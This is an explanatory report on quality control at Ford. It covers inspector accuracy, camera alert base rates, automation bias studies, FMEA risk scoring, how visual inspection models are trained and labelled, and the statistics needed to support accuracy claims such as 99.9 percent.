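In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, See had 82 professional inspectors from the nuclear-weapons programme examine 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85 percent of the defective parts, only slightly better than the industry average of 80 percent, but also 35 percent of the good ones. In See's early results, accuracy ranged from about 10 percent for some types of defect to 90 percent for others, so an average for human inspection is a poor guide to any particular check.

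People become much more likely to miss faults when only a few of the items they search are bad, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It affects trained radiologists and airport screeners as well as volunteers, and it has proved difficult to remove, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that well under 1 percent of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target. Car plants face the same difficulty, since nearly every connector an inspector looks at is fine.

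### A worked example with invented numbers

Ford hasn't published the accuracy of its cameras, so the numbers in this example are invented. A camera inspects 10,000 connections. It catches 95 percent of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the good ones.

If 1 percent of 10,000 connections are faulty, the camera catches 95 of the 100 faults. It also flags 0.5 percent of the 9,900 good connections, raising about 50 false alarms, so 66 percent of its roughly 145 alerts are real. If only 0.1 percent are faulty, the same camera catches an average of 9.5 faults but still raises about 50 false alarms, so only 16 percent of its alerts are real.

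| | 1% faulty | 0.1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty connections | 100 | 10 |
| Faults the camera catches | 95 | 9.5 |
| Faults the camera misses | 5 | 0.5 |
| False alarms | about 50 | about 50 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 66% | 16% |

The camera is equally good in both columns, but a larger share of its alerts are false when there are fewer faults to find. A plant that improves its assembly work will see that share rise unless it also improves the camera.

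Ford's cameras are probably closer to the right-hand column. MAIVS raises one flag for every 375 inspections, or about 0.27 percent, while the camera in the example flags 1.4 percent of connections when faults are common and 0.6 percent when they are rare. Even if every MAIVS flag were false, the cameras would wrongly flag only about 0.27 percent of good parts. This holds only if Ford counted every alert, not just the confirmed ones.

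In the case where 1 percent of connections are faulty, a line inspector could also check the ones that the camera passed. If the inspector catches 80 percent of faults, the industry average that See cites, and his errors are unrelated to the camera's, he finds four of the five faults that the camera missed. Only one of the original 100 faults gets through.

But the camera and the inspector may miss the same faults. Suppose that four of the five missed connectors sit behind a bracket, where neither can see them properly. The inspector can then find at most one, so at least four faults get through instead of one. He still catches 80 percent of all faults when he works alone, so testing him or the camera separately wouldn't reveal the problem. The plant has to test both on the same parts and see whether they miss the same faults.

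The assumption of 80 percent is also generous. After the camera has removed most of the bad connections, the inspector has to look at about 2,000 good ones for each remaining fault. If only 0.1 percent were faulty to begin with, he has to look at about 20,000. With faults this rare, the low-prevalence effect is likely to be strong. The second check also produces false alarms. If the inspector wrongly rejects just 1 percent of good connections, he sends about 100 of them for repair to find four bad ones.

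Alternatively, the operator could look at each flagged connector and dismiss the alert if it seems fine. With the same 80 percent accuracy, he would dismiss 19 of the 95 real faults, raising the number that get through from 5 to 24. If he pushed in every flagged connector without judging it, he would fix all 95 and make about 50 unnecessary pushes, which take a second each.

When a repair is cheap, it's better for operators to act on every camera alert than to decide which ones to trust. That changes when the repair means removing a seat. It also assumes that operators will keep acting on the alerts, and when five out of six are false, as in the right-hand column, they have good reason to stop taking them seriously.

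### Relying too much on the machine

A person and a machine can also make the same error because the person copies the machine. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system and disregard evidence against it. In aviation and monitoring work, people have followed a system's incorrect advice and missed problems it failed to flag, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

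*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. They made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
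|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI gave bad advice. The experiment measures how people respond to such advice. Its simulated AI was wrong 30 percent of the time, and no plant would keep a camera with that error rate, so the results can't be used to estimate how often inspectors would get bad advice.

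People follow bad advice even on tasks easier than rating mammograms, where the radiologists may have had good reason to defer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people classify invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, which most can do by eye. In their third experiment, 243 people each judged 60 samples. One group had AI advice, a second had the advice and a warning that AI can be wrong, and a third worked without AI. The warning helped, but people who received it still made more errors than those who worked without AI. Whether the AI's mistakes were misses or false alarms made no significant difference.

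Vicente and Matute found that people kept repeating an AI's mistakes after it stopped advising them. If this carries over to factories, an inspector who works for months beside a camera that always misses a certain fault might learn to miss it too.

The experiment closest to Ford's situation had a more encouraging result. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a test with an entire shift of factory workers at Siemens, the German industrial company. Each worker judged 200 pictures of electronic products in 35 minutes, for 9,600 judgements overall. The workers had a picture of a faultless product for comparison and an AI score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The experiment compared workers who had only these aids with workers who also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay that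 marks where the AI has located a possible defect.

| | Defects caught | Wrong AI verdicts overruled | Correct AI verdicts overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with the score only | 82.0% | 86.4% | 6.5% |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 93.0% | 96.9% | 1.4% |
| AI alone | 92.9% | – | – |

Both groups overruled most of the AI's mistakes, so automation bias was fairly mild. But the workers who saw only a score rejected correct verdicts too often, and caught fewer defects than the AI would have caught alone. The heatmap largely fixed this, presumably because workers could look at the marked spot and see whether a component was missing. Both groups took about five seconds per picture, so the heatmap didn't slow workers down.

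The Siemens workers probably resisted bad advice better because they knew the product and had a correct example in front of them. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect in an experiment where people looked for visual defects in video games. AI help improved detection, especially of subtle defects, but wrong AI output significantly lowered people's accuracy. Detailed knowledge of the defects partly offset this loss.

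This makes the content of Ford's alerts important. A bare "fail" is like the score that the first group at Siemens received, and a picture with the suspect connector marked is like the heatmap. IBM's software can mark where it has detected an item, but Ford hasn't said what its operators see.

Another way to divide the work is to let the machine settle the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to a person. The evidence for this is weak. In a version without AI, See had a second inspector recheck the parts that the first had judged with low or medium confidence. Her preliminary results looked promising, but in the finished study she found that rechecking was neither an effective nor an efficient way to improve accuracy.

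*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a related difficulty with AI outside factory inspection. It examined 122 low-confidence items, where human judgement would be most needed. The AI was right on 46 of them, and its help raised people's accuracy on those by 17.4 percentage points. On the 76 it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. When people were shown the AI's answers directly, they adopted the wrong ones more than half the time. If people are supposed to correct the machine on doubtful cases, it may be better to ask for their verdict before showing them the machine's.

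In all these experiments, people see a verdict and must accept or reject it. On Ford's lines, almost every inspection ends in a pass, which requires no response, so over-reliance would be harder to notice. An operator might push connectors in less carefully, expecting the camera to catch a loose one, or a line inspector might skip a part that the camera has already checked. See, Drury and colleagues warn that automation can turn an inspector from an active searcher into a passive monitor whose attention drifts. Nobody has reported this at Ford, but Ford has published nothing that would rule it out.

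Oppermann and colleagues include spot checks in their design as a safeguard. A person reviews individual pictures that the AI has classified and confirms or changes the result. The sample has to include plenty of pictures the AI passed, because reviewing only flagged pictures would catch false alarms but not missed defects.

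## What the specialists check before a part reaches the plant

The technical specialists check a part's design for mistakes, which cameras and line inspectors can't find. Ford describes them as "internal auditors" who run mandatory weekly design reviews and, before a part's drawings reach a factory, look for ways the part could fail.

An auditor needs some independence because an engineer who designs a tailgate latch has a launch date to meet, and admitting a weakness late in the project can delay the whole vehicle. A specialist who is free of production schedules has less to lose by objecting. Ford told Rogelberg that these are "peer" reviews, which suggests that fellow engineers judge the design, not managers. Ford hasn't said whether a specialist can stop a design, or who decides when the designer disagrees. If specialists can only advise, their objections may well be overruled to keep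 the launch on schedule.

Ford also holds daily problem-solving meetings, according to Carscoops. Automotive Addicts, summarising the same Automotive News report, describes sessions in which engineers track each defect until they resolve it. These meetings start from a known defect, unlike design reviews, which may examine a drawing that has nothing wrong with it.

This coverage credits only one catch to a named specialist, Samuel Matt. While testing a new option for the Explorer, he and his team found that part of the manual tailgate closure didn't work. The problem came from a supplier, and Ford corrected it before launch. No customer received the faulty part, so this was prevention in Ford's sense. But the team found the fault by testing a physical part, so the case doesn't show that a review can catch a fault before a part is made.

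### From "find and fix" to prevention

Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, calls the troubled 2023 Super Duty launch the catalyst for the company's change of approach. Carscoops' *Ford Fired Two-Thirds Of The Bosses* (2026) relays his interview with the Detroit Free Press, in which he said Ford would previously have sent those trucks to dealers and recalled them later. Holding them back protected customers, but it was still what Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, calls "find and fix". The plant had already built the faults into the trucks, and workers had to repair them one truck at a time.

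According to CBT News, Galhotra told reporters that Ford's software, hardware, manufacturing and supply chain teams often worked in isolation, so the company caught defects late and had to fix them under pressure.

For example, an engineer might choose a connector that meets the electrical specification but is easy to leave half-seated, and the buyer might like it because it costs a few cents less. The plant then pays workers to push loose connectors back in, and repairs to the ones it misses come out of the warranty budget. Everyone has done their job, but the people who could change the connector don't bear these costs.

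In 2023 Ford put vehicle engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under Galhotra, which made one person responsible for all their costs. In 2026 it expanded the group into Product Creation and Industrialization, which also includes the digital and design teams. Ford replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing over the same few years. Carscoops wrote in its headline that Ford fired them, but Ford says only that it "replaced" them, which could include retirements and transfers.

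Ford at first sent teams to suppliers' factories on what it calls "go see, find it, fix it" missions. Now it brings suppliers in earlier, to help test a design before production. Ford credits this with a 30 percent drop in launch issues in a year, though it hasn't said what counts as a launch issue.

Ford still uses find and fix alongside prevention. In July 2025, Ford (2025) attributed its rising number of recalls to an "intensive strategy to quickly find and fix" hardware and software issues. Less than a year later, Galhotra told reporters that Ford had moved away from that approach. Both statements can be true, because recalls repair vehicles that Ford has already sold, which design reviews can't do. The daily engine teardowns are also a form of find and fix, although Poon told Ghacham that Ford uses the results to redesign parts that wear too fast.

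### How a design review works

Ford hasn't named the method its specialists use each week. The car industry's standard method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which Ford has used since at least 1997. Ford has also connected failure mode work with design reviews in a job advertisement for a supervisor in "failure mode avoidance", whose duties include supporting those reviews.

Engineers carry out an FMEA by filling in a table together. They start with what the part is supposed to do and list the ways it could fail. For each failure, they describe the effect on the driver and rate its severity from 1 (barely noticeable) to 10 (dangerous). They then list the possible causes and rate the occurrence of each from 1 to 10, where 10 means it is almost certain to happen.

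Next they list the tests and checks that should reveal the problem, and rate detection from 1, if the checks will almost certainly catch it, to 10, if they almost certainly won't. Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. The engineers agree on a fix for each of the worst rows, put someone in charge of it, and rate the row again when the fix is in place.

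Companies rarely publish these tables, but a real one is available because Ford gave it to NHTSA in 2008. Ford's *DFMEA* (2008) is a draft analysis of the steering on a 2005 truck. Three of its rows show the method at work:

| Cause of failure | Severity × occurrence × detection | Fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect in the steering gear | 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 | Thicker shaft | 10 × 1 × 2 = 20 |
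| Object lodges in the steering | 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 | Plastic collar over a joint | 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 |
| Plant sets a steering joint off-centre | 6 × 7 × 8 = 336 | Tool that holds the joint in position | 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 |

The severity ratings don't change, because none of the fixes makes the failure less serious when it happens. The off-centre joint makes the truck pull to one side, yet it scores more than five times as high as a gear defect that could leave the driver with no steering. Someone who ranked the defects only by score would work on the joint first. That might be right, since the joint had no checks listed against it and was far more likely to go wrong, but the score alone isn't enough to decide.

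The rating change for the plastic collar is stranger. A collar keeps objects out, so it should lower the occurrence rating, but the team left occurrence at 2 and lowered detection instead. The ratings are judgements, and even a competent team can assign the benefit of a fix to the wrong rating.

The industry uses two versions of the method. In a design FMEA, engineers assume that the plant builds the part correctly and look for ways it could still fail, so detection refers to the tests they run during development. In a process FMEA, they look for ways the plant could build the part wrongly, so detection refers to checks on the line. Ford's steering table is a design FMEA, but it includes the off-centre joint, which is an assembly fault, so engineers evidently don't always separate the two.

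### A loose connector, scored two ways

Suppose an operator can leave a connector half-seated, and it may later come loose. The connector carries the picture from the reversing camera, which American safety rules require, so the team rates severity at 9. The team rates occurrence at 4 and detection at 6. Multiplying these invented ratings gives 216.

The team could use a connector that locks only when it is fully in, which would cut the occurrence score to 2 and the product to 108. Or it could put a camera on the line, like the ones in Ford's MAIVS system, which would cut the detection score to 2 and the product to 72. The camera looks like the better choice because its product is lower.

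The camera catches more half-seated connectors, but only after operators have left them that way, so the plant has to keep repairing them for as long as it builds the vehicle. If the camera fails or something blocks its view, the faults get past inspection as they did before.

The product also doesn't show how much the locking connector achieves. The ratings are ranks, so an occurrence of 4 doesn't mean twice as many faults as a 2. In the manual that most American carmakers used from 2008, a process rating of 4 stood for about one fault in 10,000 and a rating of 2 for about one in a million. Over a million vehicles, the original connector would be loose in about 100, and a camera that caught 95 percent of them would let five through. The locking connector has the worse score, but it would be loose in only about one vehicle, so fewer faults would reach customers even if nobody checked it.

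In 2019 two trade bodies, America's AIAG and Germany's VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced multiplying the three ratings with a lookup table. Engineers still rate severity, occurrence and detection, but they look up the combination in the table to find a high, medium or low "action priority". The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection. If the priority is high, the team has to improve the controls or explain in writing why the existing ones are good enough.

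| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Old product | 2019 action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original connector | 9 | 4 | 6 | 216 | High |
| With a line camera | 9 | 4 | 2 | 72 | High |
| With a locking connector | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 | Medium |
| With both | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 | Low |

The new table reverses the order of the two fixes. The camera leaves the priority at high because a failure this serious is still happening too often. The priority also stays the same if a team takes no action, according to a sheet of corrections to the handbook's Japanese edition, AIAG and VDA's *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック* (2020).

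The camera can still be the right first step. Ford says it can install a MAIVS station in two weeks, while a new connector needs new tooling and a round of approvals. The plant could then change the connector when the new part is ready.

The 2019 table also has a weakness, because a small change in one rating can change a row's priority sharply. With the camera in place, rating occurrence at 3 instead of 4 would lower the priority from high to low. A team in a hurry could convince itself that 3 is right, and an independent reviewer is useful mainly because he can ask how the team arrived at that rating.

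### What Ford requires of its suppliers

Ford hasn't published the rules its engineers follow in a review, and its FMEA handbook is available only through its supplier portal. Some Ford suppliers have published the requirements they pass on to smaller companies, which give a partial view of the rules.

In *Ford Motor Company Customer-Specific Requirements* (2025), Huf Group, a German maker of car locks, tells suppliers to follow Ford's handbook but says Ford also accepts the AIAG and VDA format. Ford added that option on 30 September 2024, according to IATF Global Oversight (2024), an office that administers the car industry's quality standard. Ford can accept the format from suppliers without adopting it, so its own engineers may still be multiplying their ratings.

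If a supplier's process can't reliably stay within its limits, the same document requires the supplier to build mistake-proofing or an automatic check of every part into the process. A temporary manual inspection at the end of the line isn't enough.

Ford also wants suppliers to remember old mistakes. SMP Automotive's *Ford Motor Company Customer Specific Requirements for Suppliers (Tiern)* (2025) requires a "foundation FMEA" for each type of process, such as stamping or riveting. This is a master table of what the company has learned from earlier problems, and engineers start from it whenever they launch a new part. If they discover a new way for the part to fail, they must add it to both the part's own table and the master table, and suppliers must use software that keeps the two consistent.

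Suppliers also have to run a "reverse FMEA" once the new equipment is working. Engineers and operators go to the machine and try to make bad parts and get them past the checks. For the loose connector, someone might push it only halfway in and see whether the camera detects it. This can reveal failures that nobody thought of in meetings.

### What experience adds

Even with a master table of lessons from past failures, Ford needs its veterans, partly because they may remember details the table leaves out. In Ford's steering analysis, the team noted the numbers of old recalls beside some of the causes. Two of these numbers appear next to badly made joints, along with the decision to use a larger bolt. A young engineer who reads the row learns that there was a recall, but someone who worked on it may also know how the joint came apart and which earlier repair didn't hold.

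An experienced engineer may also recognise an old weakness in a new part. A bracket on an electric truck might crack for the same reason an exhaust hanger did in 1998, but nobody would find the connection by searching the records for brackets.

Veterans also know how suppliers make things. In an interview with Noble (2026), *Ford CEO talks about shaping a long-term quality culture*, Farley gave the example of low-pressure casting, in which gas pressure pushes molten metal up into a mould. He called it a complicated skill that Ford and its suppliers are short of, and said technology can't substitute for this kind of know-how. A casting can match its drawing on the outside and still have small holes inside. Someone who has run the process knows where the holes tend to form and can ask how the supplier looks for them.

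The hardest thing to write down is which requirements are incomplete. The steering analysis was based on a life of 10 years or 150,000 miles. Ford has since raised its target for engines and transmissions from the same figures to 15 years or 225,000 miles, and now accounts for unusual use such as long periods of idling. An engine could have met every old requirement and still worn out early in a truck that idles all day on a building site. Ford credits the new target to customer feedback, internal testing and data from connected vehicles, so veterans' memories aren't the only way to find such gaps.

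Experience can also mislead. An engineer who has spent 30 years on petrol engines may focus too much on the failures he knows and miss a new one in a battery. Ford could compare the faults in parts the specialists reviewed with those in parts they didn't, but it has published no such comparison. The case for the specialists' reviews therefore rests on the argument for checking parts early and on a few examples.

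Outside review isn't new at Ford either. The steering analysis lists "Fresh Eyes Reviews" among the checks for parts that might get in each other's way, and the name suggests that engineers from outside the project looked over the design. Ford's recent change may therefore mostly be to give an existing method more people, more time and a compulsory weekly meeting. Automotive Addicts reports that Ford more than doubled its number of specialists. If the roughly 350 additions account for that increase, Ford had fewer than 350 before.

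### Teaching younger engineers

The specialists also have to pass on what they know. Ford said in its statement to Rosenholtz that they work alongside newer team members and teach "the next generation to prevent problems before they ever start". Moore calls this mentoring.

Almost nothing is known about how the specialists teach younger engineers. Ford hasn't said whether each specialist has assigned trainees, how much time the teaching takes or how many younger engineers take part. None of the coverage quotes a younger engineer who has been taught this way.

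Much of the teaching probably happens in the design reviews. A junior engineer presents a connector, and a specialist asks what happens if the operator pushes it only halfway in. The junior engineer has to find an answer, and will probably ask the same question about the next connector without prompting. If the specialist just corrected the rating, the junior engineer would learn much less.

A lack of FMEA training probably wasn't the main problem, because Ford already had people who taught the formal method. In 2018 its careers page described a Failure Mode Avoidance team that coached engineers in making designs more robust. But when experienced engineers left, the younger ones lost the chance to learn from them. The new specialists will also retire, many of them presumably within a decade or so, and Ford will then depend on what their trainees have learned.

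## How expert judgement gets into an inspection model

Besides reviewing designs and teaching younger engineers, the specialists work on Ford's AI. Rogelberg writes that they "reprogram" AI tools to prevent glitches. Rosenholtz also uses "reprogram", but neither article attributes the word to anyone at Ford. Poon said that to improve some of its AI and automation tools, Ford had to make sure they were "trained by the most experienced individuals", according to Politis' *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Checks Fall Short*, a Cypriot article that relays the BBC's reporting.

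Ford has disclosed little else about this work. It hasn't named the tools, described the data the specialists supply or said how many of the 350 are involved. It also hasn't published a test of any tool before and after the specialists worked on it.

The veteran specialists may not work on the factory cameras. Poon runs hardware engineering, while Barger, who explained the cameras at AutoTech, works in manufacturing IT. WardsAuto's report of Barger's talk covers how Ford trains the inspection models but doesn't mention the specialists.

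"Reprogram" would suit software built from written rules, such as a program that checks a drawing against Ford's design requirements, because an engineer can rewrite those rules. An inspection model has no list of rules about connectors, so changing its results normally means changing the training pictures, their labels or the score that triggers an alert. If the specialists do work on the cameras, Poon's word is the better one.

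### What Ford has confirmed about the training

Manufacturers train inspection models in much the same way, and Ford has confirmed parts of the procedure. The details in the Ford column come from Barger's talk and Ford's article about its Hangzhou plant.

| Step | What Ford has confirmed |
|---|---|
| Define the faults | Cameras look for missing components, misaligned assemblies and wrong parts |
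| Collect pictures | Both good and bad examples; 15 to 30 pictures for a new model in China |
| Label the pictures | No details |
| Train the model | 3.5 hours in China |
| Set the threshold for an alert | No details |
| Test on unseen parts | 99.9 percent accuracy in China, with no description of the test |
| Put the model on the line | It runs on phones and returns a pass or a fail |
| Correct it from feedback | A supervisor closes each flagged fault; no details of retraining |

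The rest of the procedure described here is general practice, and Ford may do some of it differently.

### Defining the faults

IBM says visual checks are hard to automate partly because a defect can be any size and appear anywhere on a product. Engineers make the job manageable by pointing the camera at one small area and listing the faults that matter there. Where a connector should be, the faults might include a missing connector, one that is only halfway in and one meant for a different version of the vehicle.

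Someone who has worked with the part for years can name faults that a newcomer wouldn't think of. For example, a connector might look fully seated but have a wire trapped under it, and wear through the wire's insulation after a year. An experienced person also knows when a picture can't show whether the part is sound and the plant needs an electrical test instead.

Ford's specialists could contribute a good deal at this step without labelling any pictures. Their design reviews should identify serious failures that the existing checks would probably miss, and the places where those failures would be visible are obvious places to put a camera. Ford hasn't said whether it chooses camera positions this way.

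### Collecting and labelling the pictures

Pictures of bad parts are scarce because nearly every part on the line is good. At Hangzhou's rate of one potential defect in 8,400 inspections, a plant would need about 126,000 inspections to collect 15 such pictures. Those 15 would show a mixture of parts and faults, and perhaps only one or two would show the connector in question.

Engineers often create faults on purpose. They pull a connector halfway out, photograph it, push it back in and photograph it again. Staged faults can look too neat, though. An engineer may leave the connector straight, whereas on the line it might sit at an angle because the cable behind it is too short. Someone who has repaired hundreds of these faults can stage them as they really occur.

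The good examples should also include harmless differences, such as a smear of grease, a cable that hangs lower than usual or a connector in a slightly different grey. Otherwise the model may flag them as defects. It also helps to photograph good and bad parts under the same light. If all the photos of bad parts come from a bench in the engineering office, the model may learn to recognise the bench rather than the defect.

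Then someone labels each picture. For a model that classifies whole pictures, the labeller attaches a verdict such as "connector fully seated". For a model that looks for particular items, the labeller also draws a box around each item. Most pictures are easy enough that almost anyone could label them.

The hardest images to label are those near the boundary between good and faulty. Suppose a connector sits a millimetre short of its normal position. A junior engineer might label it good because the gap is so small, while an experienced one knows that the latch closes in the last millimetre and that this connector will work loose. Better still, he can tug on the connector before anyone photographs it. If it comes out, he labels the image "faulty" however good it looks, and the label then includes the result of the tug, which someone looking only at the image wouldn't have.

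Experienced inspectors also disagree, and a team has to settle those disagreements before training the model. One inspector may reject any visible gap, while another may tolerate half a millimetre. If each labels pictures by their own standard, the model receives contradictory labels for the same kind of gap. The usual remedy is a written standard with sample pictures of acceptable and unacceptable parts, which operators and line inspectors can also use.

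### Training, and when to raise an alert

During training, the program gives each picture a score and compares the score with the label. It then adjusts its internal settings slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The program isn't given a description of a latch, so the expert's knowledge of latches has to reach it through his choice of pictures and labels.

Older inspection systems relied on explicit rules, such as requiring the gap between connector and socket to be less than 12 pixels wide. Such a rule is easy to understand and fix, but the 12-pixel limit stops working if the truck is a little closer to the camera than usual. Castro, an IBM supply chain executive, writes in *AI visual insights drive manufacturing efficiency gains* that rule-based systems often flag good parts, which people then have to check by hand. *Case Study* (Vaish and Hollinger, 2023) contrasts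 these traditional techniques with the newer approach, using IBM's software and car manufacturing as its example.

A trained model usually produces a score, and engineers choose the score at which the operator gets an alert. Suppose that a model scores 10,000 connections from 0 (surely good) to 100 (surely faulty), and that 100 of them are faulty. With invented results, the choice might look like this:

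| Alert at a score of | Faults caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 good connections |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 99 | 200 |
| 50 or more | 95 | 50 |
| 80 or more | 85 | 10 |

Every row uses the same model. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 catches four more faults and adds 150 false alarms. If the operator needs five seconds to check each connector, the extra alarms take about 12 minutes. Repairing four faults that reach the end of the line, at three hours each, takes 12 hours, so the lower threshold is clearly better.

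It would be a bad choice for a connector behind a panel that takes ten minutes to remove. Checking the same 150 alarms would then take 25 hours and save 12. The right threshold also depends on how dangerous the fault is, since a plant should accept many more false alarms for an air bag connector than for a badge. The people who have repaired the part or handled the warranty claims have this information, which isn't in the pictures.

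The table also shows why a figure for false alarms means little without one for misses. Castro reports that IBM's own factories, which began using the software in 2018, reduced false alarms by 20 percent, but he gives no figure for missed defects. The software may well have been better than what it replaced, but IBM could also have achieved that reduction by raising a threshold and letting more faults through.

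### Testing the model and putting it to work

Engineers next test the model on new parts, not just new pictures of the parts used in training. If eight of ten pictures of one connector go into training and the other two into the test, the model has in effect already been trained on the answer.

Ideally, the test parts are chosen by someone who didn't choose the training pictures. A person who chooses both will probably think of the same faults each time, and the model can do very well on those while missing every fault that person forgot. An experienced inspector who had no part in the training can try to get faulty parts past the camera, much as Ford's suppliers have to do with their own checks when new equipment starts up.

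Many plants then run the camera for a while without letting it stop the line. People inspect as before, the software records its results, and engineers review every case where the two results differ. Sometimes the camera is right and the inspector is wrong, which is another reason to have someone experienced decide these cases.

Once the camera is in use, operators supply the corrections. Castro says that analysing their feedback improves the model over time. At Ford, a supervisor already has to close each flagged fault. If he also recorded whether the part was really faulty, every flag would produce a new labelled picture with almost no extra work. But a supervisor whose line is stopped may click whatever closes the case fastest, so someone should check a sample of the labels before using them for training. The labels would also leave out missed faults, because a miss produces no flag. Engineers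 have to get pictures of those faults when people discover them further down the line or after the sale.

### Ford China's 15 to 30 pictures

Ford's most specific claims about training come from its article on the Hangzhou plant in China. The article calls the method "Small-Sample Agile Training" and says engineers need only 15 to 30 pictures and 3.5 hours to train a new model. It reports 99.9 percent accuracy in "complex scenarios" such as checks of the chassis and door trim.

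Thirty pictures can be enough because engineers usually start with a model already trained on a huge collection of everyday photographs, which can pick out edges, shapes and textures. They then adjust it to tell two kinds of connector picture apart, a method called transfer learning. Ford hasn't said that it works this way, but it would be hard to explain so few pictures otherwise. A fixed phone also makes the task easier, since it photographs the same small area from the same angle every time.

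Thirty pictures, 15 of good examples and 15 of bad, can't cover many kinds of fault, different suppliers' parts and the light at different times of day, so the choice of each picture matters. A single check probably involves only a few of the Lincoln Nautilus's 300-odd configurations, but somebody has to know which ones look different at that spot.

The 3.5 hours are only a small part of the two weeks Ford needs to set up a station. Ford presumably spends the rest mounting the phone, connecting it to the plant's systems and testing it.

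Changan Ford seems to want more of its own staff to train models. "Self-service" in IBM's August 2026 announcement presumably means plant engineers can create an inspection without calling in a supplier. IBM sells the software, so its announcement is better evidence of what the two companies intend than of how well the models perform.

### What 99.9 percent would mean on the line

If a plant builds 1,000 vehicles a day and runs 50 camera checks on each, it makes 50,000 checks. At 99.9 percent accuracy, 50 of the results are wrong each day.

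Those 50 errors could be a nuisance if they are false alarms, or a serious problem if they are missed faults. Suppose 0.1 percent of the parts are faulty, which is also 50 a day. A camera that catches every fault but raises 50 false alarms is 99.9 percent accurate, and so is one that passes every part and misses all 50 faults.

An accuracy percentage means little when faults are rare. Hangzhou reports that its cameras intercepted nearly 100 potential defects in 840,000 inspections. If those were the only defects, a phone that passed every part would have been right about 99.99 percent of the time, which is better than the accuracy Ford claims. A useful test has to report both the share of faulty parts the camera catches and the share of good parts it passes, but Ford has published neither figure.

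The number of flags also looks low. An error rate of 0.1 percent would have produced about 840 wrong verdicts in 840,000 inspections. If most of those were false alarms, the plant should have had far more than 100 flags. The most likely explanation is that the plant left false alarms out of its count. The cameras may also do better in daily use than in the test, or many of the errors may have been misses that nobody noticed.

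### How many test pictures it takes

Ford hasn't said how many pictures it used to measure the 99.9 percent figure. The sample size matters because even a mediocre model can get every picture right in a small test.

A model that is wrong once in every 1,000 pictures has a 0.999 chance of getting any one picture right. Its chance of getting 1,000 in a row right is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37 percent, so it could easily get a perfect score on a test of that size. For 3,000 pictures, the chance falls to about 5 percent. A model that gets all 3,000 right therefore either has an error rate below one in 1,000 or has had the kind of luck that comes once in 20 tries. Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000.

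The same reasoning works for any error rate. If the error rate is *p* and the test has *n* pictures, the chance of a perfect test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* × *p* is about 3, and *p* is about 3 divided by *n*.

According to the rule of three, after *n* tests without an error, one can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

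| Pictures tested without an error | Error rate could still be as high as | Accuracy the test supports |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The 15 to 30 pictures that Ford's engineers use for training couldn't possibly establish 99.9 percent. Engineers often hold back about a fifth of their pictures for testing, which would leave six out of 30. Six correct verdicts are compatible with an error rate of nearly 40 percent. (The rule of three gives 50 percent here, because the approximation is poor for such small tests.)

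Ford may have run a separate, much larger test. The Hangzhou phones have taken plenty of pictures, and a few people could check 3,000 of them by hand in days. But 3,000 pictures are enough to support a claim of 99.9 percent accuracy only if the model makes no mistakes. With one mistake, the test needs about 4,700. A model that gets three wrong out of 3,000 scores exactly 99.9 percent, but its true error rate could be as high as 0.26 percent. In the imaginary plant, that would mean about 130 wrong verdicts a day instead of 50.

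The rule also works only if each picture is an independent trial. A hundred pictures of each of 30 connectors are much closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. If all the pictures come from one sunny week in May, they show little about how the model will do in December.

Most importantly, engineers have to apply the rule to faulty parts separately. To support a claim that the camera catches 99.9 percent of faults, they would need to test about 3,000 faulty parts without a miss. At Hangzhou's interception rate, the plant would need about 25 million inspections to find that many. A claim of 95 percent is much easier to test because it requires only 60 faulty parts, all caught, and an experienced engineer could prepare 60 realistic bad connectors in a day or two.

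Ford makes an even bolder claim in its article about a camera system that protects people on its stamping lines, where presses shape sheet metal. The system recognises human joints and postures, and Ford says it detected 100 percent of unauthorised entries with no false alarms. Again, Ford does not give the number of trials. If engineers staged 100 entries and the system detected them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3 percent. A rate that would be acceptable for inspecting trim clips would be alarming for protecting people beside a press.

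### Keeping a model accurate after launch

A model that passes its test in March can be unreliable by September, even if nobody has altered it, because the parts or the lighting have changed. A supplier may switch to a darker plastic, a new model year may bring a different connector, or a lamp above the station may fail. On Ford China's motor line, adding a red light raised the share of parts that passed first time from 50 to 98 percent, and losing such a light could presumably undo the gain.

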